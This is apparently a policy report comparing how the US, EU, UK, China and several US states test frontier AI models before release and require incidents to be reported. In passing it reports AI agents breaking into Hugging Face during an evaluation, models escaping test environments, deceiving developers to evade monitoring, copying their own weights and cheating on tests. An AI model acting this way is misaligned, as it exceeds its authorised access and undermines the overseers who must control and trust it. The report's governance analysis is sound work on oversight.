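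Axios reported on 4 August that the White House does not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September for information about the framework's contents, its legal basis and the companies taking part (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from left and right asked for publication that month. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may also share those models with foreign governments. By early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement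 with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret do not apply to the procedure, because publishing who makes the decision, how long they have and whether a company can object would reveal nothing about how to break into a computer.

### The agreements with CAISI

CAISI's agreements with developers are older and broader than the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said that the two older agreements were continuing under updated terms. When NIST announced the new agreements, it said that the agreements provide for testing before and after release, including in classified settings, and that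 specialists from across government can take part. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", and a bad result can lead to nothing more under the agreements alone.

The order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the country's cybersecurity agency, while NIST, which houses CAISI, got a consulting role through the commerce secretary. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish where possible, noting that its public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. CAISI still published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so any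 ban was not total at that point. The NSA is better equipped to judge hacking, but a hospital choosing software cannot use a classified result.

### How voluntary is it?

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, five weeks before the framework was ready. At the government's request, it instead gave access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that after the export controls on Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of politics, had reached the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026)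 on the day of OpenAI's restricted launch.

The two cases show that the administration can delay a release when it wants to. They do not establish that every release now needs its permission, and both came before the framework. A licensing law would have to specify a standard and would normally provide a way to appeal, but under the present arrangement a company may face a delay with neither. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant the president temporary power to delay releases, with disclosure and court review.

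Britain's arrangement is more plainly voluntary, since no British statute obliges a frontier developer to submit a model to AISI. The institute's influence comes from its technical skill, developers' wish to know what it finds, and publication. A developer that disregards a finding risks seeing it in a public report, though AISI depends on the same developers for access to the next model. AISI also depends to some extent on the US government, whose request that American companies withhold unreleased models from it lasted until October. Axios found it unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner under the American framework.

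### Laws that make developers test their own models

The EU has the most detailed testing duty. Article 55 of its AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including red teaming, and assess and reduce the risks they find. The Act does not specify which tests to run or what counts as a bad score.

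A Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in much of the detail. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A signatory sets levels of risk in advance, decides which it would accept, and goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the signatory can't find anyone qualified. It then reports to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, at about the time of release, and does not have to wait for an answer.

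Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it had to prove its compliance by other means.

Among the places where developers test their own models, the EU attaches the firmest consequences to a bad result. If the Commission doubts a company's account, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access, including to source code. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect.

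California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The law defines that risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, through autonomous crime or hacking, or because a model has escaped its developer's control. Before releasing a model, the developer must publish a summary of its assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not forbid release if the result is alarming. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to these duties. Violations include breaking the company's own rules and making false statements about the danger.

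New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the prohibition and brought the law, which takes effect in January 2027, close to California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, across states and countries, on requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks. There is much less agreement on what should happen when a model does badly in testing. Congress might yet displace the state laws, since one draft bill would override state rules on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

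Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct or stop a violation. The fine for ignoring an order is at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. For a frontier developer, the order and the publicity would matter far more than the fine.

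All these laws leave the first judgement to the company that wants to sell the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises safety claims for still resting entirely on developers' own tests or on assessors they choose. This is a fair description of what the American state laws require, but "entirely" is an overstatement given the work of AISI and CAISI.

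### China's official filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. They require providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if they offer the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The requirement is formally a filing, but in practice officials examine the application, can test the service, and can withhold the registration a provider needs to launch. A bad result therefore delays or prevents a launch, which does not routinely happen under any other arrangement in the table.

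The national standard that underlies the filing, in force since November 2025, also defines a bad result more exactly than rules elsewhere do. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The assessor puts at least 1,000 questions from a test bank to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A 10% failure rate might be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be far too high for working instructions for a nerve agent.

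Chinese officials have turned to frontier risks more recently. Version 2.0 of the country's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which its cybersecurity standards committee and other bodies released in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends testing and graded safeguards, but it is guidance, so a company can't fail it as it can fail the content test. China thus has the strongest pre-deployment check in routine use, but built it mainly for other risks. To extend it to hacking or biological weapons, the regulator would need new tests and people able to run them, but not a new kind of legal power.

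### Does a computation threshold pick the right models?

Most of the laws above use training computation to decide which models need a test. A common way for a developer to estimate it in advance is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The six comes from two operations per weight to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. A model that uses a trillion weights and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations.

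The figure of 10²⁶ operations entered American policy in 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of models above it to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California and South Korea use the same figure. The EU chose 10²⁵. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the others. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, has many more weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, its training comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold, although it competed with the leading American models of its day.

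A fixed threshold for training computation becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after about 3.3 years, and a threshold fixed at the original level would no longer catch it. Training computation also excludes the computation used to run the model. In AISI's tests, the same models completed far longer hacking tasks without further training when they could use more tokens. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's outputs, which gives the small model abilities that would otherwise take more computation to train.

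Lawmakers have built in corrections for these weaknesses. California counts later fine-tuning towards the total and requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. South Korea adds tests of capability and impact, which can exclude a large, harmless model but can't bring in a small, dangerous one. The EU presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. Only the EU's correction deals directly with a model like DeepSeek-V3.

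The NSA's benchmark avoids the problem by measuring hacking ability directly. But it can't be applied until there is a model to test, it doesn't measure any other danger, and a developer planning a training run can't look up the threshold. A better design would use both computation and capability. Developers whose models exceed a low computation threshold would have to notify the regulator and run a few inexpensive tests, and the results would determine which models get a full evaluation. Including a harmless model would then be a small burden, so the threshold could be low enough to catch most of the dangerous ones.

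### Should the duty start at release or at internal use?

A duty that starts at release comes too late for dangers that arise while a developer uses a model internally. Developers often do this for weeks or months before they sell the model. Staff may connect it to the company's code, computers and research, with fewer safeguards than a customer would get. During that time, an outsider could steal the weights, or an agent could do damage by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an evaluation that involved no customers.

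The American order would allow testing to start early, since developers can ask about models still under development. But the framework seems to favor later testing. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies in August to submit models as close to public release as possible. One practical reason to wait is that results from an early version may not apply to the finished one. However, the company may have been using the model for months by the time it is tested.

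China's Interim Measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. South Korea's act applies to businesses that develop and provide AI, so it may not cover a model that never leaves its developer. The position in the EU is unsettled. The Act's duties apply mostly when a model is placed on the market, and one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) excludes some purely internal uses, but also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Code is clearer about internal use, since signatories must judge the risk acceptable before they continue developing or using a model, as well as before they release it.

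California addresses internal use most directly. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around their oversight. They must send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of this risk every three months, unless they have proposed another reasonable schedule. Three months is a long time in this field, and the state has no right to test the model.

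The main objection to requiring tests earlier is that internal use has no clear beginning. Engineers constantly produce new versions and try them out within hours, so a government could not test each one. Government testing would also expose a company's most valuable secrets to more people. Both are reasons against government testing at that stage, but the law could still require developers to do their own. A company can keep every version away from its main systems until staff have tested it for hacking and for attempts to evade control, and a regulator can ask for proof. Government evaluators could then concentrate on the version that is nearly ready for sale. This division also fits the evidence on negative results, since developers can repeat their tests for months, while an outside evaluator may get only a few weeks.

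### Voluntary access or a binding duty?

A large advantage of voluntary access is that it already works to some degree. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out in May that developers could give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, with "no new legislation and no novel legal authority". CAISI was already testing models under such agreements. A legislature might take years to pass a testing law and would have to guess what to test for, whereas the parties to an agreement can change the tests next week. Confidential sharing is also easier, because developers hand over versions with the safeguards removed, which they might resist giving to an agency that could use the findings to fine them. The institute also warns that any compulsory check before release would become a political tool for whichever administration controls it.

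The events of June weaken that last argument, because the administration acquired much of that influence without a mandatory pre-deployment check. The rest of the case depends on companies wanting to take part, and those with the most to hide have little reason to. Politico reported in 2024 that three of four major developers had not given the British institute the access they had promised. Competition also discourages testing, since a developer that delays a launch to test loses customers to one that doesn't. A binding duty to test removes that disadvantage, at least among companies under the same law.

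The effect of a legal duty also depends on the agency's staffing. In its comments on a proposed blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that a required assessment binds only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity", because an understaffed agency would either delay every release or let models through after a superficial look. The blueprint assumes a new industry of private assessors, but the institute suggests that government assessment might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. CAISI is small, so it would still have to hire many more people before the duty began.

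A law could combine the two approaches by making access to the model compulsory and leaving the choice of tests to specialists, who would keep the dangerous details secret. It would also need to specify what happens after a bad result, even if the developer only has to fix the problem and test again before release. The EU comes closest to this, since the Commission can obtain access and require changes, but a developer can launch without waiting for its verdict. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are, the government has the specialists and much of the access, but it has no published rule on what it or the developer must do after a bad result.

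## What counts as an incident, and who must be told

Some dangers appear only after testing, and governments mostly depend on developers to report them. A reporting law has to specify which events count, who must report them and to whom, how fast, in how much detail, and what the recipient may do with the report. The list of events matters more than the deadline, because a company doesn't have to report an event that isn't on the list.

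| Rule | Who reports | First report due | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in imminent danger, as in California | January 2027 |
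| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Emergency agency and attorney general; in imminent danger, as in California | January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025, enforceable a year later |
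| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | National market surveillance authority | With the high-risk duties, from December 2027 |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other companies | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial internet regulator | November 2025 |

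### A narrow definition in three American states

California's law defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events, in the text given by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
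- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

A theft of weights is therefore reportable only once somebody has died or suffered an injury. An incident counts as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. If an agent broke into a hundred companies and copied their customer records, hurting nobody and doing $200 million of damage, its developer would have to report this only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so California probably requires OpenAI to report that intrusion only if the agents also deceived the company in that way.

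Any developer of a large enough model must report incidents, whatever its revenue, but the law's civil penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Few companies smaller than that could afford to train such a model.

The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer need not explain the cause or describe a repair, though it may file an amended report when it learns more. Members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The emergency office must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing trade secrets and security. SB 53 does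 not require the office to warn other developers, even if their models have the same weakness.

New York has copied the four events almost word for word in its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers do not have to report under the act until January 2027.

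California and New York start the clock differently, which could matter as much as the gap between California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours. California counts from "discovering" the incident, and a cautious legal department could argue that the company has discovered nothing until its investigation is over. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so a company can't postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. New York's new office can also write rules requiring more information after an incident, which could make up for the limited detail in the initial report.

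Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law uses the same definition and New York's 72-hour deadline, and DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes together as a de facto national standard. If Congress or a federal agency creates an equivalent reporting rule, California and New York can let developers comply with that instead. New York would still require a copy of each federal report, but California could designate a federal rule under which it receives no reports.

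### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death or badly damaged building is enough, whereas most items on the American list require at least an injury or a billion dollars in damage.

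The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into the deadlines in the table, which run from when a signatory knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches expressly covers the copying of weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself. Signatories must also report much more than Californian developers do, including the chain of events, the model involved and, as it becomes clear, the root cause. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers that haven't signed, such as Meta, are bound only by the Act's general wording, which doesn't set a fixed number of days.

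Article 73 of the Act sets similar deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a power grid. The company that provides the system reports to the authority in the country where the harm occurred. If the system runs on a frontier model, the model's developer may not be the one who has to report. Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, so the article has little to apply to for now.

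China has the shortest deadlines, which the Cyberspace Administration set in its rules for network security in general. The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*, in force since 1 November 2025, sort incidents into four grades and require reports of the upper three. The lowest reportable grade includes direct losses above 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) and leaks of personal data about more than a million people. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour, and most other companies within four. They can send the basic facts first if they don't yet know the cause, but must send a full account within 30 days of finishing their response.

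These rules cover harm to networks, systems and data. A chatbot that helped someone make a poison would not cause such harm, so its provider would have nothing to report under them. The Interim Measures on generative AI separately require providers to report illegal content they discover, but set no fixed deadline. China's fast reporting, like its official filing, is therefore strongest for problems regulators already handled before frontier models.

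### Weights stolen at noon on a Monday

At noon on Monday 7 December 2026, a developer that operates in all these places discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. The developer doesn't know who did it, and as far as it can tell, nobody has been harmed.

| Place | If nobody has come to harm | If the theft has already led to an injury |
|---|---|---|
| China | Possibly by 4 p.m. on Monday, to the provincial internet regulator | The same |
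| EU, Code signatory | By Saturday 12 December, to the AI Office | The same |
| California | No report | By Tuesday 22 December, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York and Illinois, once their laws apply | No report | Within 72 hours, which would be noon on Thursday |
| United Kingdom, and US federal AI law | No report | No report |

The Chinese entry is uncertain because the weights are still on the developer's servers. The company may have lost a great advantage, but it would be hard to say whether its direct losses reach 5 million yuan. The theft might also qualify if officials regard the weights as important data whose loss threatens national security. If the company counts as critical infrastructure, it has until 1 p.m. to report the theft.

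The American entries in the middle column are the most surprising, since all three state laws mention stolen weights. Their 24-hour rule for emergencies doesn't cover theft alone either. It applies when a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", and a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after somebody has died or been injured. Read literally, these laws wouldn't require a developer to report a theft even if it knew that a terrorist group had the weights and planned to use them next week. Most executives would call the FBI anyway, and other laws may apply. For instance, a 2023 securities rule requires a company listed on an American stock exchange to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But that rule is meant to inform investors, and it doesn't depend on what the thief could do with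 the model.

Weights worth more than $1 billion would not meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe in this case. The law counts intangible property, but it also requires the model itself to have done something, such as evading its developer's control or committing an unsupervised theft. The argument for a catastrophe would be much stronger if the model had copied its own weights to an outside server. A fall in the company's share price would not help that argument, because the template shared by all three states leaves little room for that kind of loss, and California and New York exclude it outright.

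The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered theft, accidental release or escape of weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that version, the developer in this example would have had 72 hours to report the event. The 2026 amendments replaced that definition with California's.

### Should near misses count?

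Until someone gets hurt, the stolen weights are a near miss, and so are most of the events that worry AI researchers. The case for reporting them is partly about timing. Nobody can recall copied weights, so a government that learns of the theft after the first injury has lost the time when a warning would have been most useful. The rest of the case is about learning. If a certain kind of failure leads to harm with probability p, and the failures are independent, the average number of failures up to and including the first harmful one is

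1 / p

If one such failure in fifty causes harm, a regulator told only about harmful failures will miss an average of 49 harmless ones before it receives its first report. Any of those might have exposed the same faulty monitor.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system in which American pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Neither protection covers crimes or actual accidents.

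The objection is that AI developers would have far too much to report. If every attempt to cheat in a test counted as a near miss, then at the rates AISI found, a developer that ran 10,000 similar tests would have to send the government roughly 780 to 1,410 reports. Officials would struggle to find the dangerous cases among them. Worse, a company could file fewer reports by testing less or keeping poorer logs, which would hide the failures the rule was meant to reveal. Developers also don't agree on how strangely a model has to behave before it counts as a near miss, whereas pilots can usually tell when two aircraft have come too close.

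These are good reasons not to require developers to report everything, but they don't justify leaving out stolen weights. A legislature could list a few serious near misses, such as theft of weights, an agent breaking into an outsider's computers, or the failure of a main monitoring system, and set a short deadline for reporting them. Developers could send statistics on the rest every quarter. The European Code already takes a small step in this direction, since signatories who report a serious incident should include any related pattern they have noticed, such as data on near misses.

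On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include expanding incident reporting, but they are not yet law (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Eight days earlier, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) had warned in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that the state would need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also count triage, deciding which reports deserve attention first, among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. The state would gain little from a wider definition of an incident without enough people to triage the reports.

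### Reasons to keep quiet

Even where the law clearly requires a report, a company has reasons not to send one. Its account of what went wrong might help someone sue it. Customers may leave, and rivals may learn how its systems work. If the weakness hasn't been fixed, a leak from the regulator's office could lead to a second attack. Companies that look hardest for incidents also find the most, so a developer that reports them honestly can look more dangerous than a careless competitor.

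Suppose a company cares only about money. Let C be what reporting costs it, q the chance that the authorities find out about an unreported incident, F the fine, and H the additional harm to its business if people learn that it hid something. Silence is cheaper when

C > q × (F + H)

If the fine is California's maximum of $1 million, the chance of discovery is 30% and H is zero, a company would save money by staying silent whenever a report would cost it more than $300,000. A frontier developer could lose that much if a single customer left over the report. New York's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations raises that threshold only to $900,000. Most of the deterrent therefore has to come from the likelihood of exposure (q) and the damage that follows (H).

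Lawmakers can also lower C, for example by making clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of fault. Under American medical device rules, a manufacturer's report is not necessarily an admission that its device caused the harm, and under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, notifying the authorities does not by itself increase a company's liability. China's measures go further and allow officials to reduce or waive punishment for an operator that took reasonable precautions, handled the incident properly and reported it. The California and New York acts contain no comparable promise, though New York's preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible.

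Who receives the report also matters. In California and New York it goes first to an office that can't sue under the incident provisions, although either office may share it. In the Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer sends its report to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, who enforces the law. That speeds up enforcement, but it gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to make the "short and plain statement" as short as possible.

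All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Confidentiality makes it less risky for developers to be candid, and some details, such as a working method for stealing weights, should stay secret anyway. But other developers can't fix a weakness they never hear about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the governor before SB 53 passed, recommended adverse-event reporting, which is already familiar in medicine. Medical regulators publish much of what they receive, with patients' names removed, because doctors elsewhere need it.

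Whistleblower protection increases q. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing covered employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who reported every month and inform their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

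California's whistleblower chapter protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a theft of model weights would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow coverage to late amendments. The whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the reporting chapter does, since it includes weight thefts that cause only loss of property. A security specialist can therefore be covered for handling the risk of a kind of theft that the company doesn't have to report.

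DWT considers Illinois's whistleblower protections stronger than California's and notes that New York's act has none. The comparison with California needs some qualification, because the firm lists an anonymous channel and monthly updates as Illinois's additions, but California's SB 53 already includes both. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

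### How many incidents are there?

Countries define incidents differently, which makes it hard to add up their reports. The OECD tried to make the reports comparable in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, published in February 2025. The framework has 29 items, seven of them compulsory, and they include the date, the kind and severity of harm, the people affected, the industry and the AI system involved. The OECD defines an "incident" as an event that has already led to harm and a "hazard" as one that could plausibly do so. The stolen weights would start as a hazard and might later become an incident.

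The framework provides a common form but does not require anyone to fill it in. If officials in Brussels and Sacramento both used it, they could tell whether two reports described the same event, or whether similar failures were occurring in hospitals on both continents. The form would not help with an event that one of them never heard about.

In the absence of official figures, people often cite counts based on the news. The OECD runs a monitor that searches press articles for incidents and hazards, and the AI Incident Database, a volunteer-supported project, also relies heavily on published reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in that database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. This doesn't mean that AI became 56% more dangerous, or even that 56% more went wrong. The number R that ends up in such a database is roughly

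R = N × s

where N is the number of incidents that happened and s is the share that someone noticed, a journalist covered and an editor added. If N stays at 10,000 and s rises from 1% to 2%, the count doubles from 100 to 200 although nothing has changed in the world. Newspapers have hired more AI reporters, which raises s. A fake video of a politician is far more likely to make the news than a break-in that a developer's security team deals with quietly, so s also differs greatly between kinds of incident. Even a perfect count would need a denominator, since a service with twice as many users could have twice as many incidents without becoming any less safe. Databases of this kind are useful for finding out what can go wrong, and poor for measuring how often it does.

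Mandatory reports should eventually do better, because the law specifies who must send them and what they must include. But California has published no count of the reports it received in 2026. Its emergency office must produce anonymised annual summaries from 1 January 2027. New York's start in 2028, and the Illinois bill set a January 2029 deadline for its first. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may also have to leave out details that would identify a company.

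The Governor of California's announcement referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It did not say how many, if any, had been formally reported to the state. Developers had to report an incident only if it injured someone, caused damage on a catastrophic scale or involved certain kinds of deception. California's first summary could therefore show zero critical safety incidents for the same year.

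## How an incident is handled, and what happened in July 2026

A developer's staff should already be limiting the damage from an incident by the time the company reports it to a regulator. How well they can do this depends largely on what the company decided beforehand, such as which activity to log and who can stop a model without asking first. In July 2026, OpenAI had to respond after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. Both companies and a team of outside investigators have published accounts that show which warnings OpenAI had and what it did about each.

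### The steps of a response

| Step | Who acts | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Security staff with automated monitors, or an outside victim | Logs that cover training and tests as well as public use |
| Judge severity | The engineer on call, with safety and security specialists | Written severity levels, with examples |
| Contain | The engineer on call, then a manager for larger steps | Authority to stop a run, and tools that can do it |
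| Preserve logs | Security staff | Copies that the model can't reach or alter |
| Warn those affected | A named manager, with legal advice | Up-to-date contacts at suppliers, platforms and other developers |
| Find the cause | Security staff, researchers and outside investigators | Detailed records, and agreed terms of access for outsiders |
| Repair | The engineers who run the system | Clean copies to rebuild from |
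| Retest | Testers who did not make the repair | A safe place to repeat the failure |
| Publish lessons | Senior managers | Rules on what has to stay secret |

Judging severity is difficult because most alerts are false. Suppose a share r of a developer's agent runs is dangerous. A monitor catches a share s of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. The chance that an alert is real is then

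P(real) = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

If 10 runs in 100,000 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest, staff receive about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. An engineer who dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time. But a needless pause costs far less than a missed intrusion. If a pause costs K and prevents a loss of L when the alert is real, pausing is the cheaper choice whenever

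P(real) > K / L

If a pause costs $1,000 and an intrusion costs $1 million, the engineer should pause for any alert with more than a 0.1% chance of being real, which in this example means every alert. Few people would work this out at three in the morning with a colleague's experiment at stake, so a company needs to write the rule down in advance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule the company adopted after the break-in. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

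Containment can destroy evidence. Wiping a computer removes the intruder but also the record of what the intruder did, so responders copy the storage first if they have time. AI agents leave extensive records, much of them misleading. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, notes that Hugging Face's records were full of the agents' running commentary and test code that looked like malicious software. It advises rebuilding from clean copies instead of relying on a reconstruction of the attack that may be wrong.

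Responders may need AI to read so many records, and they should test the model beforehand. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff first tried commercial frontier models, but the safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that CAISI assessed the same month, and ran it on the company's own computers. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

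Victims need a warning before the cause is known. A supplier whose passwords have been stolen needs to change them at once, even if nobody will know for a month how the thief got in. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the next victim may not be a member.

Once the damage has stopped, investigators need employees to admit their mistakes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends blameless post-mortems, in which investigators look for what went wrong without punishing the people involved. It also recommends regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through their response to a past or imagined incident. Staff might discover in an exercise, before a real incident, that the only person who can stop a training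 run is on a plane.

### China's four phases

China has begun to apply its general emergency system to AI. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of one and warn people early. The third phase is response and rescue, and the last is recovery and reconstruction. Officials have used the system for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang and colleagues describe. That September the national cybersecurity standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines follow the same four phases, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs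 and outputs.

By December 2025, twelve companies worldwide had published frontier safety policies, in which developers commit to certain tests, thresholds and safeguards. Zhang and colleagues fit these policies into the first two Chinese phases. Developers prepare for an emergency by deciding which safeguards to add at each threshold, and they monitor for one by testing their models at set intervals, since a rising score can give warning before anyone is hurt.

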